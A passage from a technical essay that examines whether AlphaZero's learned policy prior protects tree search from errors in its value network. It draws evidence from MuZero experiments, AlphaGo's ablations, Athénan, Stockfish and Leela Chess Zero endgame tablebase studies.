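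MuZero shows a similar pattern. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, then tested the final networks on 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. The learned model's errors were generally larger on the early games, which the final program would no longer play. This comparison is a little crude as a guide to errors during search, because the early games differ from current play in many ways, whereas a search usually leaves trained play by a single odd move.

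### Does the policy lead to positions that the evaluator knows?

In positions from training games, the prior almost has to favour moves that lead to more such positions. The policy network learns from the search's visit shares. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero also samples its moves in training games from these shares, more randomly in the opening than later. The moves that the policy learns to favour therefore also produce the positions that the value network trains on.

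The link between the prior and accurate evaluations is weaker a few moves into an unusual line, because the policy network is also extrapolating there. The move it rates highest may not lead back to positions like those in training.

Familiar moves can also be bad. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) describes a problem for programs that learn a prior from visit counts. If most actions are bad and rewards are rare, a short search spends most of its visits on bad actions. Training then raises their priors, and the next search visits them even more. An experiment in the paper confirmed this. Such a prior could keep the search where the evaluator is accurate and still make the program play badly.

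A more direct challenge comes from Grupen and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. They studied AlphaZero on Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four, and found that its policy and value predictions contradict each other in many positions. To measure this, they built a second policy from the value network alone. It looks at the position after each move, takes the value estimate $v(a)$ and turns the estimates into probabilities:

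$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)}}.$$

The misalignment in a position is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_p, \pi_v)$, where $\pi_p$ is AlphaZero's standard policy and $\pi_v$ is the distribution over moves implied by the value network. It is zero if the two distributions give every move the same probability.

This measure can exaggerate the disagreement between the policy and value networks. Suppose a Connect Four position has one winning move and six losing ones, and both networks are perfect. If the values 1 and −1 are used directly in the formula, $\pi_v$ gives the winning move a probability of only 55%, while the policy gives it 100%. The misalignment is about 0.59, even though the networks agree on every move.

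Grupen and colleagues' other measure does not have this problem. It is the squared difference between the value network's estimate and the position's true value from the game tree. Many estimates were wrong, some badly, and the network generalised poorly to positions that training had rarely or never visited. Yet the full program played an optimal strategy. According to Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), the policy network played considerably worse without search, so good results from the full program can hide faults in both networks.

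The researchers then changed the training method to bring the two predictions into line. Compared with ordinary AlphaZero, their method, VISA-VIS, reduced:

- policy-value misalignment by up to 76%
- value error on unfamiliar positions by up to 50%
- average value error by up to 55%.

Ordinary training had therefore left a lot of avoidable error. One reason may be that AlphaZero's loss function has separate terms for the policy and the value, and neither term requires the two to agree.

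The high error on rare and unseen positions supports the claim that evaluations are more accurate on play close to training. But where the policy and the value network contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If the value network is wrong about moves that the policy favours, staying close to the prior doesn't keep the search where evaluations are accurate.

Some disagreement is necessary, however, because a prior that always matched the value network would lead the search to the moves that network overrates. The prior can protect the search only where it gives such a move a low probability. The misalignment figures do not measure how often that happens, because they count every disagreement equally, whichever network is right.

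### The MuZero experiments

The most direct test of the whole argument is *What model does MuZero learn?*, by He and colleagues. They used three environments without randomness:

| Environment | Agents | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 30 | 100,000 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 30 | 1 million |
| Atari Breakout | 20 | 500,000 |

The paper's text gives 20 agents for Breakout, though its appendix lists only ten random seeds.

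He and colleagues first checked how well the learned model predicts rewards. From positions that MuZero itself reached, they took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. For each sequence, they compared the total reward that the model predicted with the reward from the real environment, and calculated how likely MuZero was to choose that sequence. In all three environments and throughout training, the error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to get stronger as training went on. They suggest that it does so because MuZero's choices become less random, so its training data covers fewer alternatives.

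They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. The model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies, which is a problem for any search meant to find a much better policy using an early model. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test there looked five steps ahead rather than ten.

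MuZero's model was most accurate when predicting MuZero's own behaviour, but even then it was accurate only over short stretches. Its errors were close to zero for the first step or so and grew steadily up to the five or ten steps it was trained to predict.

He and colleagues next compared search using the learned prior with search using a uniform one, running both versions with the learned model and with the exact rules of the environment. A good prior helps any search of limited length by directing it to good actions, so removing the prior can lower performance even when the model is accurate. The runs with the exact rules control for this effect. If the prior helps more with the learned model than with the exact rules, the extra benefit may come from avoiding the model's errors.

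In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior mattered more with the learned model than with the exact rules. Its advantage over a uniform prior shrank quickly with longer searches when the rules were exact, but not when the model was learned. This would be expected if the uniform prior led the search to states where the model's predictions were wrong, since a longer search can make up for a slow start but can't correct those predictions.

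Without the prior, search with the learned model was of limited use in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two environments. With the prior, a long enough search beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than a search with the exact rules did.

Breakout is the exception. The search failed there without the prior, but the prior helped no more with the learned model than with the exact rules. The search may therefore have failed because good actions in Breakout are hard to find without guidance. Even with the prior, searching in the learned model never beat the policy network alone, so there is no reason to think the prior was protecting a useful search from errors.

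Finally, He and colleagues measured the errors inside the search. The model's predictions for the lines that the search examined were more accurate with the learned prior, which kept the visits closer to the policy, than with a uniform prior. This is the only measurement that connects the prior directly to smaller errors in the search, and it covers only Cart Pole, after 2,000 of the 100,000 training steps.

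The tasks also have few actions. Cart Pole has two and Lunar Lander has four, so a search with a uniform prior can try them all almost immediately. In Go, it would have hundreds of moves to try, many of them bad.

To isolate the learned model, He and colleagues also replaced MuZero's value network with random play. They scored the end of each searched line by playing random actions inside the model, up to a total horizon of 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. Training had unrolled the model for only ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, so the random continuations took it well beyond its training, whichever prior the search used. Ordinary MuZero does not use random continuations, so the experiment may exaggerate how much the model harms normal play.

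Most importantly for chess and Go programs, the errors in this experiment come from a learned model, which AlphaZero does not have. The results strongly suggest that a prior helps MuZero avoid its model's mistakes in small tasks, but we would need separate evidence that a prior helps AlphaZero avoid its value network's mistakes.

### Searching without a prior under exact rules

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual search in trained MuZero agents with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search. They also collapsed when the search used an exact simulator of the environment, which left the value network as the only learned part it relied on.

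In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent has five possible actions. With five passes, the breadth-first search looks at the position after each action and takes the action with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy network without search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network probably makes larger errors on actions that the policy gives a low probability.

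The learned value in another Sokoban program was noisy. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) reports that value estimates for positions near a given one had a standard deviation of 2.43, while moving one step closer to the solution raised the value by only 1.34 on average. If all of that variation were independent error, and only one of five actions made progress, choosing the highest estimate would find the right action about 35% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

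The breadth-first experiment changed more than the prior, however. The search also passed the highest value up the tree instead of the average, and it chose the action with the highest Q-value instead of the one with the most visits. Both changes give a single overrated position more influence over the choice of action. The collapse shows that a value network's errors can ruin a search that uses the exact rules, but not how much of the damage would have occurred under PUCT with a uniform prior. Hamrick and colleagues also did not measure the value errors directly.

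In another experiment, which kept the prior, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on between 5 and 100 mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, then tested them on new mazes. Scores began to fall at 125 passes per move with the learned model, but not until 3,125 with the exact simulator. The later decline can't come from a learned model, so they attribute it to errors in the value network and the prior. They think this decline was gentler than the collapse under breadth-first search because the prior kept the search closer to the policy. As in the toy case, a prior can delay the harm without preventing it.

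*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) added search to MR.Q, a robot-control program that normally follows its policy network. The search method came from TD-MPC2, a program whose learned model is about as accurate as MR.Q's. TD-MPC2 samples short sequences of actions, keeps the best and samples again near them. With this search, MR.Q's average score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on one set of tasks and from 0.84 to 0.65 on another, and its value estimates became too high in nearly every environment tested.

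The explanation is partly specific to these programs. Their value functions learn how well the policy network would do if it continued from a position, but the search acts differently. *DPMPC* (2026) splits the resulting error into the value function's ordinary error in learning its own target and the mismatch between the policy and the search, which vanishes when the two behave alike. AlphaZero trains its value network on the results of games that the search played, so most of the mismatch should be absent. The damage to MR.Q is therefore probably a poor guide to how large the damage would be in chess or Go.

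To fix the problem, Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, which penalises actions on which the ten disagree, rather than holding the search closer to the policy. The new program scored 1.54 and 0.81 on the same two sets of tasks. On three of four benchmarks, it beat three programs that instead train the policy to imitate the search. With only two value functions, the score on the first set of tasks fell by 0.63.

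*Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) instead searches every sequence of actions to a fixed depth in an exact simulator, then corrects the values. The correction allows the action that the original policy would have chosen to have a different amount of error from the others. It estimates both amounts from the difference between a position's value and the sum of the next reward and the value one step later. A search can therefore encounter overrated actions often enough to need protection from them, but that protection doesn't have to come from a prior. Strong game engines that search without a learned prior are further evidence that other protection can work.

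### Errors that survive a deeper search

In the toy case, the result depends mostly on whether the search exposes an error by examining the positions that follow the move. Guei and colleagues tested something close to this. They followed MuZero's model along real games and averaged its value estimates over 1, 15 or 30 successive positions. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 positions were much more accurate than single estimates, because estimates that were too high offset others that were too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference, because the model's errors were consistently in the same direction.

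MuZero played better with more passes in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman its scores fell once the search reached thousands of passes, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. So in Go, search seems to correct many of its own errors, even with a learned model. But Guei and colleagues averaged along lines that the program had played. If the search favors a move because it is overvalued, the positions that follow may well be overvalued too.

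KataGo, which searches with exact rules, has made some errors that a little search corrects and others that long searches often miss. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, even a small amount of search stopped the attack that tricked KataGo into passing too soon, presumably because looking ahead shows that passing loses. The ring attack still won most games against KataGo's longest searches. In both cases an opponent steered the game toward the error, so neither shows how often KataGo's own search would lead it into such positions.

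The prior is most useful against errors like the ring, which persist however deep the search goes, but it helps only if the policy network does not have the same error. AlphaZero's policy and value come from one network trained on one set of games, so a pattern the network did not learn to recognise from those games can make both the prior and the evaluation wrong.

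## Search without a learned prior

Removing the prior while keeping the evaluator is one way to measure how much the prior protects a search. AlphaGo's developers did something close to this in 2016, and other researchers have built strong programs with no learned prior.

### AlphaGo's component test

AlphaGo scored positions by averaging its value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, which played the game out using a fast, weak move predictor. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues report a tournament between versions of the program that lacked one or more parts. Each version had 5 seconds per move on the same machine. The table gives their Elo ratings.

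| Evaluator | With the policy network | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2890 | 2077 | 813 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 | 522 |
| Rollouts only | 2416 | 1457 | 959 |

The policy network had a rating of 1517 when it played without search. On this scale, a player rated 230 points higher than its opponent wins about 79% of games, and one rated 813 points higher wins about 99%.

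The versions without the policy network still had a prior, which came from a much simpler predictor, a linear formula over small patterns of stones. The full program used this predictor as a stand-in until the policy network's probabilities arrived. An even simpler version, used in the rollouts, predicted 24% of expert moves, compared with 57% for the policy network. The test therefore compares a good prior with a crude one. A uniform prior would probably have done even worse.

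The ratings are also rough. The version that searches with the value network and rollouts is rated 560 points above the policy network alone, so it should win about 96% of their games. It won 52%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The policy network may have added so much because it narrows the search. One run of the policy network ranks every legal move, whereas ranking 250 moves with the value network, which is about the same size, takes 250 runs. The program can use the time it saves to look further ahead. A policy network can also pick out moves that usually fail but are decisive when they work, which are worth searching even if their average result is poor.

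The other explanation is that the policy network protects the search from errors in the value network. Suppose a position is lost but the value network gives it a fair score. Moves that leave the misleading features on the board keep that score, while moves that improve the player's real chances may expose the weakness and score lower. A search guided only by the value network would then choose moves that hide the weakness.

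The ratings are slight evidence for the first explanation. If the policy network mainly guarded against the value network's errors, removing it should have hurt the version with no value network least, but it hurt that version most. This isn't conclusive, because rollouts make errors too, and rating differences at different levels of play are hard to compare.

AlphaGo's value network was also trained on positions that followed random moves. For each of its 30 million training positions, the developers' program played a game up to a random point, made one legal move completely at random, and finished the game with the policy trained by self-play. It kept only the position immediately after the random move. The network should therefore have been less likely than AlphaZero's to overrate a single odd move.

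### An experiment to separate the explanations

The two explanations overlap, because a wide search is also a shallow one, and a shallow search relies more on raw evaluations. Replacing the value network with a perfect evaluator would not distinguish them. With perfect evaluations, a program plays perfectly once it has tried every move, so the prior would no longer be useful under either explanation.

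A better experiment would use a game with a solver, such as Connect Four, and build an artificial evaluator by adding random errors to the true values. These errors would match the trained value network's in average size and in how long they persist from one move to the next, but they would be spread evenly over common and rare positions. The experiment would then run the search with each combination of prior (learned or uniform) and evaluator (trained or artificial).

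If the prior only narrows the search, it should help about equally with both evaluators. If it also keeps the search away from positions that the value network misjudges, it should help more with the value network than with the other evaluator. He et al. used a similar design to compare a learned model with exact rules, but they were studying errors in the model.

The experiment should also vary the number of search passes, since a longer search makes up for inefficiency but not for persistent errors. The programs would need to play a fixed opponent as well as each other, because the gap between them can also close when the search with the learned prior runs long enough to encounter the same errors.

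### Choosing moves by value alone

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that included the policy and value networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero as separate players. Each policy network played its most probable move. Each value network scored the position after every legal move, and the program played the move with the best score. The tournament ratings have margins of error of 16 to 25 points.

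| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400-pass search with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing moves by value alone beat the policy network in both programs, by enough to win about 78% of games for AlphaZero's networks and 67% for Leela's. This method should be very vulnerable to self-exploitation, because it has no prior, looks at no replies, and plays a move based on a single evaluation. It would have played terribly if these value networks often gave bad moves the highest score.

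The value network has one advantage in this comparison, because it runs about 30 times per move and the policy network runs once. But scoring more moves also gives it more chances to overrate one. Hamrick and colleagues tried the same method in Sokoban, with five actions, and it did much worse than the policy network. The danger of trusting a value network on unlikely moves therefore seems to vary a lot between domains.

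The search with both networks was stronger still, by more than 400 points in each program. That gain combines the effects of the search and the prior, and the tournament did not include a 400-pass search with a uniform prior.

*Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) used value networks from Polygames, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, in a UCT search, which ignores the policy network. In 11×11 Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of the board, the best exploration constant was zero. A search with no exploration bonus won 73% of games against one with a constant of 1 at 94 passes per move, 69% at 640 and 65% at 1,600.

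UCT's bonus pulls the visits towards an even spread over the legal moves. Without it, the search follows the highest average evaluation, so the version that played best was also the one that maximised the evaluator hardest. This suggests that in Hex, wasted passes hurt play more than the evaluator's errors did. The comparison had no PUCT version, so it doesn't show how much the policy network would have added.

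These tests all measured playing strength. The claim about protection concerns the evaluation error at the positions the search visited, which none of them measured. A program can be strong and still occasionally play an overrated move, if its opponents make worse mistakes. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* does measure evaluation error, but over the legal positions of small games, including many that a search would never reach.

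### Programs that never had a policy network

A stronger challenge to the prior's importance comes from programs trained without one. Athénan, developed by Quentin Cohen-Solal, learns only a value for each position. It plays with a method called unbounded best-first minimax:

1. Starting at the root, follow the move with the best current value for whichever player is to move, until the line reaches a position that the search has not expanded.
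2. Score the positions after all the legal moves there.
3. Go back up the line and give each position the value of its best move for the player to move.
4. Repeat until time runs out, then play the move that the search has selected most often at the root.

The method has no exploration bonus, so nothing in it favours familiar moves. It follows the line the evaluator currently rates highest, so it maximises an imperfect evaluator about as directly as a search can.

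For training, Athénan uses a variant called Descent, which follows each line to the end of the game so that the tree is updated with true results. In *Athenan*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave compared the whole system with Polygames on eight games, giving both the same hardware and 15 days of training. They rated both by their results against a basic Monte Carlo search with random playouts. Athénan reached Polygames' final level in about 2 days. With a more informative score for finished games, such as the margin of victory, it needed less than half a day.

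Athénan and Polygames continued training on 13×13 Hex to a total of 120 days and were tested against MoHex 2.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion. Polygames never won a game. Athénan rose well above MoHex's level with the more informative score but stayed below it without that score.

Athénan also played the Polygames networks that had come first or second in a 2020 tournament. Those networks had trained for about a week on 100 or more graphics processors, whereas Athénan's had trained for 30 days on part of one. *Minimax Strikes Back* gives Athénan's win rates:

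| Athénan's time per move | Breakthrough | 8×8 Othello | 10×10 Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 66% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 46% | 94% | 79% |
| 15 seconds | 35% | 71% | 71% |

Athénan's lead over Polygames shrinks with more thinking time, and in Breakthrough (a race to cross the board) Athénan falls behind. A longer best-first search may find more lines that the evaluator overrates, or Polygames' search may gain more from the extra time. We can't determine from match results which explanation is right.

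Cohen-Solal (2025), in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, reports that Athénan won 48 gold medals in five Computer Olympiads, where it beat several reimplementations of AlphaZero.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prior, because Athénan also differs from AlphaZero in its search, its training data and the values it learns. Its developers also ran the tests. Polygames is a weaker benchmark than KataGo or Leela Chess Zero, which have each had years of work on a single game. Still, Athénan wins tournaments, even though a program that relies so heavily on its evaluator's highest scores should be prone to self-exploitation.

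Stockfish does the same at the highest level of chess. Ruoss and colleagues call Stockfish 16 the strongest chess engine as of 2024. In their tournament it was rated 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position, against 2858 for Leela Chess Zero with 400 passes, though the two did not have equal time. Its evaluator is a small, fast neural network trained on the value estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish, which relied on human chess knowledge.

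Stockfish searches with alpha-beta, a form of minimax that skips moves which can't affect the result. Suppose the program has found a move worth 0.5 and is now examining a second. If the first reply to the second move leaves the program with only 0.3, the search can drop the second move without examining other replies, because the opponent can choose that one. Pure alpha-beta finds the same value as a full search to the same depth.

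Stockfish narrows its search further by sorting moves using hand-built rules and what worked elsewhere in the tree, then looking less deeply at moves far down the order. Like a policy network, this ordering directs more of the search to some moves than others. But Stockfish makes its final choice by value, and a move's place in the order adds nothing to its value. In PUCT, a move with a low prior needs a clear advantage in Q-value to collect the most visits. Stockfish's success suggests that chess programs need some way to concentrate the search, but that their final choice doesn't necessarily have to favour the moves a policy prefers.

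TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, is an older example. It looked one or two moves ahead, evaluated positions with a learned network, and played at the level of the best humans without a policy network. Its lookahead still ended in the network's evaluations, so *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which compares it with AlphaZero, goes too far in saying that errors in the network do not degrade the improvement from this kind of lookahead.

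If programs without a learned prior can resist their own evaluation errors this well, AlphaZero's strong play is not by itself evidence that its resistance comes from its prior. Some of that resistance may come from features AlphaZero shares with these programs.

### The case that wide search had better training

A defender of the prior can reply that these evaluators were built for wide search. AlphaZero trains its value network only on positions that occur in its games, so the training data includes few positions reached by moves the search examined and rejected. Athénan trains on every position its search expanded. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave counted about 296 times as many training positions for Athénan as for Polygames over the same period, even though Athénan evaluated fewer positions.

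If Descent's evaluator overrates a move, the search explores that move first, computes a lower value from the positions beneath it, and adds the corrected value to the training data. Training can therefore cover the positions the search reaches, instead of relying on a prior to keep the search where the evaluator has been trained.

*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) supports this reply. It trained evaluators with an alpha-beta search and varied what they learned from. The figures are win rates:

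| Training data for alpha-beta | Othello | Hex | Clobber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every searched position | 55% | 80% | 63% |
| Positions played, with the search's values | 32% | 44% | 46% |
| Positions played, with the final result | 44% | 28% | 50% |

Training on every searched position was best in all three games. But more coverage was not enough by itself, since a Monte Carlo search without a policy did slightly worse in Othello and Clobber when it trained on its whole tree. Many positions in such a tree get few visits, so their values may be too inaccurate to learn from.

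In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues trained chess evaluators on an even wider range of moves. The networks learned to predict Stockfish's value for every legal move, including the terrible ones, in about 530 million positions. The largest network then played whichever move it rated highest, with no search or prior, and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans. Choosing the highest-rated move can evidently be safe enough for strong play when the evaluator has been trained on many bad moves.

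The reply is less convincing for the value networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. They learned from self-play games in which a prior guided every search, yet when used to score every legal move, each chose better moves than its policy network. Noise at the root and random move selection put some odd moves into those games, which may have been enough to train the value networks to judge positions one move away from typical training play. The test doesn't show what would happen in a long search through several odd moves in a row.

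### The opponent's replies

In a two-player game, the search also looks for the opponent's best reply, so one accurately evaluated reply is enough to expose an overrated move. Suppose the evaluator gives move A a value of 0.55 and overrates move B at 0.70. A best-first minimax search expands B first and finds three replies, which lead to positions worth 0.72, 0.68 and 0.30 to the program. The opponent would choose the last, so B's value drops to 0.30 and the search turns to A.

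But if the 0.30 is an error, the search drops a good move and won't return to it until A's value falls below 0.30.

The toy case from the previous section shows how much depends on who moves last. It had three sound moves, worth 0.5 each, and thirty odd ones, worth 0.2 each, with much larger evaluation errors on the odd moves. Suppose a minimax search looks at every line to a fixed depth, with thirty moves for each player at every later turn. Suppose also that later moves don't change the true values and that each final position has its own independent error.

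| Last move searched | Best odd move appears worth | Best sound move appears worth | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's first move | 0.80 | 0.54 | odd |
| The opponent's reply | 0.00 | 0.42 | sound |
| The program's next move | 0.65 | 0.57 | odd |

When the opponent moves last, the search picks the lowest evaluation among the replies, so large errors count against the odd moves. They count in the odd moves' favour again when the program moves last. The example is extreme because no move after the first makes a real difference. In a real game, a bad move usually has a refutation, and most evaluators will score the resulting position correctly once the search has played the refutation out.

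Puzzles such as Sokoban have no opponent, so a search that backs up the highest value selects only for overestimates. This may be one reason the performance of Hamrick and colleagues' search collapsed in Sokoban while chess programs play well.

### Averaging and counting visits

AlphaZero's developers suggested that averaging, which cancels errors that vary from one position to the next, explains its advantage over minimax programs. Cohen-Solal gives reason to doubt this. He tested several searches on 22 games with the same learned evaluators, including a search that works like AlphaZero's but without a policy. Each search played against a version of best-first minimax that could score many positions at once. Scores run from −100% (all losses) to 100% (all wins), with 10 seconds per move:

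| Search | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best-first minimax, most selected move | −23% |
| Best-first minimax, highest-valued move | −34% |
| Alpha-beta | −54% |
| AlphaZero-style averaging without a policy | −77% |

The averaging search came far behind, which suggests that averaging is not essential for coping with a neural network's errors, but the gap varied by game. In chess, the averaging search scored −86%, compared with −42% for best-first minimax when it played the highest-valued move. In 9×9 Go, the two were about level, at −26% and −23%. Averaging may have been at a disadvantage because the evaluators had trained on minimax values. A search that averages without a prior also spends many of its passes on poor moves, and AlphaZero's averaging may work well only because its prior keeps those moves out of the average.

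The first two rows of the table differ only in how the program picks its move after the search. Playing the most selected move instead of the highest-valued one gained 11 points. Cohen-Solal compares the choice to a vote, because the most selected move is the one that looked best most often during the search. A move whose value rises sharply only in the last few passes will not be chosen. In *Minimax Strikes Back*, the same change raised Athénan's win rate against Polygames in 10×10 Othello from 71% to 98%. AlphaZero also plays its most visited move, so it has this protection regardless of its prior.

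AlphaGo averaged over two evaluators, rollouts and a value network, as well as over positions. In the component test, adding rollouts to the value network gained 713 points with the policy network and 422 without it. Rollouts and the value network make different mistakes, so a move needs a good evaluation from both to get a very high score. AlphaZero lost this safeguard when it dropped rollouts.

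### Exact rules and final results

When a searched line reaches the end of the game, programs that are given the rules use the true result instead of an estimate. As the game nears its end, these results make up more of the tree.

A search that has found a proven draw may still choose a line that its evaluator wrongly rates as winning. Athénan reduces this problem with a technique called completion. *Minibal* (2026) describes how the program marks each position whose value is exact, to distinguish proven results from estimates.

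Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also cite a proof that best-first minimax and Descent find the best strategy given enough time. In a finite game, exact results eventually replace every estimate that matters. A game like Go would take far more time than any computer has, so in practice the evaluator's estimates still determine most moves until late in the game.

### Retraining on the search's own games

Self-play also corrects some of the errors that the search exploits. If AlphaZero overrates a sacrifice, the search chooses it in training games and the program loses them. Training then lowers the value of the positions that followed, so the next version rates the sacrifice lower. Overrated moves are easier to correct than underrated ones because the program seldom plays a move that it underrates.

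The correction can be slow. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that the value network gets far fewer independent training targets than the policy network. A game of 100 moves yields 100 sets of visit shares but only one result. The paper also notes that search improves the policy only when the value estimates are accurate enough, so slow value training can hold back policy improvement.

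Tests that remove the prior from a finished program may exaggerate how much a program needs one to avoid self-exploitation. During training, the prior keeps the program from playing many odd moves, so the value network's errors on those moves can remain uncorrected. Removing the prior afterwards exposes these errors, which a program trained without a prior would have had many chances to fix.

AlphaGo is unusual because its value network learned from games that the self-play policy played without search. If AlphaGo's search kept choosing some overrated move, the training games would not have included the consequences.

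## When the prior hides the move that matters

The prior can cause self-exploitation as well as prevent it, because a low prior delays good moves and overrated ones alike. The delayed moves can include the opponent's reply that would expose a mistake. Suppose move A is worth 0.55 and move B looks worth 0.60, but one of the opponent's thirty replies to B wins by force. If that reply has a prior of 0.1% and at first looks no different from the others, the search tries it only after about 1,000 visits to the position after B. An 800-pass search therefore plays B. With a uniform prior, the search would try the winning reply within about 30 visits to that position and drop B.

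### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best Go player of the previous decade, by four games to one. Two moves from the match became famous. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised its developers, and Lee's move 78 in the fourth led to his only win. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of each move being played at one in 10,000.

Google describes the 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 as the chance that a human would play the move. For move 78, it says only "again, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". Both figures probably come from the policy network that DeepMind trained to predict human experts' moves, which also supplied AlphaGo's priors. If so, the search started with a prior of around 0.01% for each move. Neither figure measures how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to choose it after searching.

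Move 37 was AlphaGo's own move, so it was at the root of the tree, where every pass of the search brought it closer to its first visit. In a long search, the penalty for leaving the prior becomes so weak that a small advantage is enough to overcome it. With $c = 1.25$ and 100,000 visits, a move that looks one percentage point better than the favourite ends up with most of the visits, even if its prior is 0.01%. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the move must have had a very high Q-value to overcome its low prior, but that would be true only of a short search.

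Move 78 was harder to find in advance because it was a reply, and only simulations that went through AlphaGo's preceding move could reach it. AlphaGo kept the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next, so if it had hardly examined a reply, it began its next turn with little analysis to build on.

But once Lee had played the move, its prior no longer mattered. AlphaGo could search the new position with its full budget, yet it still went wrong. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said during the game that the mistake was move 79, and that the value network's estimate stayed at about 70% until it fell sharply around move 87. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's programmers, later said that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation. The low prior on move 78 can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared, but both networks contributed to AlphaGo's failure to recover.

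### Leela Chess Zero in solved endgames

Chess endgames with few pieces are one of the rare cases where we can check which moves a search should have found. Tablebases are databases that list the result of perfect play for every such position. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on positions where some legal moves keep the best possible result and others are mistakes, meaning they turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

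The table shows how often a strong network made such a mistake, first when it played the policy's top move without search and then when it used search. The five-piece figures come from a sample of about 830,000 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen.

| Search passes | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
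| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With 400 passes, the search made about 95% fewer mistakes than the policy in the five-piece endgame, and the reduction was larger with four pieces. The policy did worst on wins and draws of uncommon length, short or long. Search corrected most of its mistakes on the short ones, and the mistakes that remained were mainly in positions that take many moves to resolve.

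When the search made a mistake, the policy had usually made one too. The prior may have kept the search from finding a better move, or the value network may have misjudged the position as well. Haque's case studies help distinguish these explanations. In each of these four positions, one player can win but may play a move that gives up the win. The values are the network's first estimates after each move, on a scale from −1 to 1.

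| Endgame | Winning move: prior, value | Drawing move: prior, value | Search's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 9.7%, 0.35 | 10.7%, 0.01 | win, after a few passes |
| Pawn against rook | 28.4%, 0.85 | 32.3%, 0.91 | draw, until about 12,000 passes |
| Queen against queen | 7.3%, 0.27 | 7.0%, 0.28 | draw at 400 passes, win at 800 |
| Pawn against pawn | 35.6%, 0.11 | 34.8%, 0.15 | draw, until about 2,700 passes |

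None of these examples shows a low prior hiding a winning move. The nearest case is the pawn against the rook, where the policy slightly preferred the drawing move, but the winning move still had a prior of 28%, high enough for the search to examine it thousands of times. The problem was the drawing move's Q-value, which stayed higher for about 6,000 passes.

The last two cases are examples of self-exploitation under exact rules. The policy ranked the right move first, but the search abandoned it because the value network overrated the alternative. In the pawn endgame, the value network's estimates along the winning line stayed close to a draw until both sides had promoted their pawns to queens, then rose above 0.99. The priors were too close together to keep the search on the right move.

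In a more extreme example, from the five-piece endgame, the policy picked a winning rook move, and so did the search for its first 36 passes. The search then chose drawing moves until about 80,000 passes, when it settled on a different winning move. Haque concludes that search makes play worse when the value network's error is large throughout the positions that follow a move. This fits the finding by Grupen and colleagues that an AlphaZero program's policy and value network often contradict each other.

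However, a low prior has few chances to do harm in these endgames. Each position has at most a few dozen legal moves, so a search of 400 passes can usually try any move with a moderate prior. The study is better evidence about what happens after a search first visits a move than about how often a search on a full Go board never visits it at all.

Haque also tested a much weaker network from early in training. In most of the four-piece endgames, the weak network with 400 search passes made more mistakes than the strong policy with no search. With a pawn against a rook, it made 60,605 mistakes in about 5.5 million positions, against 13,227 for the strong policy. The weak network's prior and evaluations were both poor, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

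### What two attacks on KataGo show about the prior

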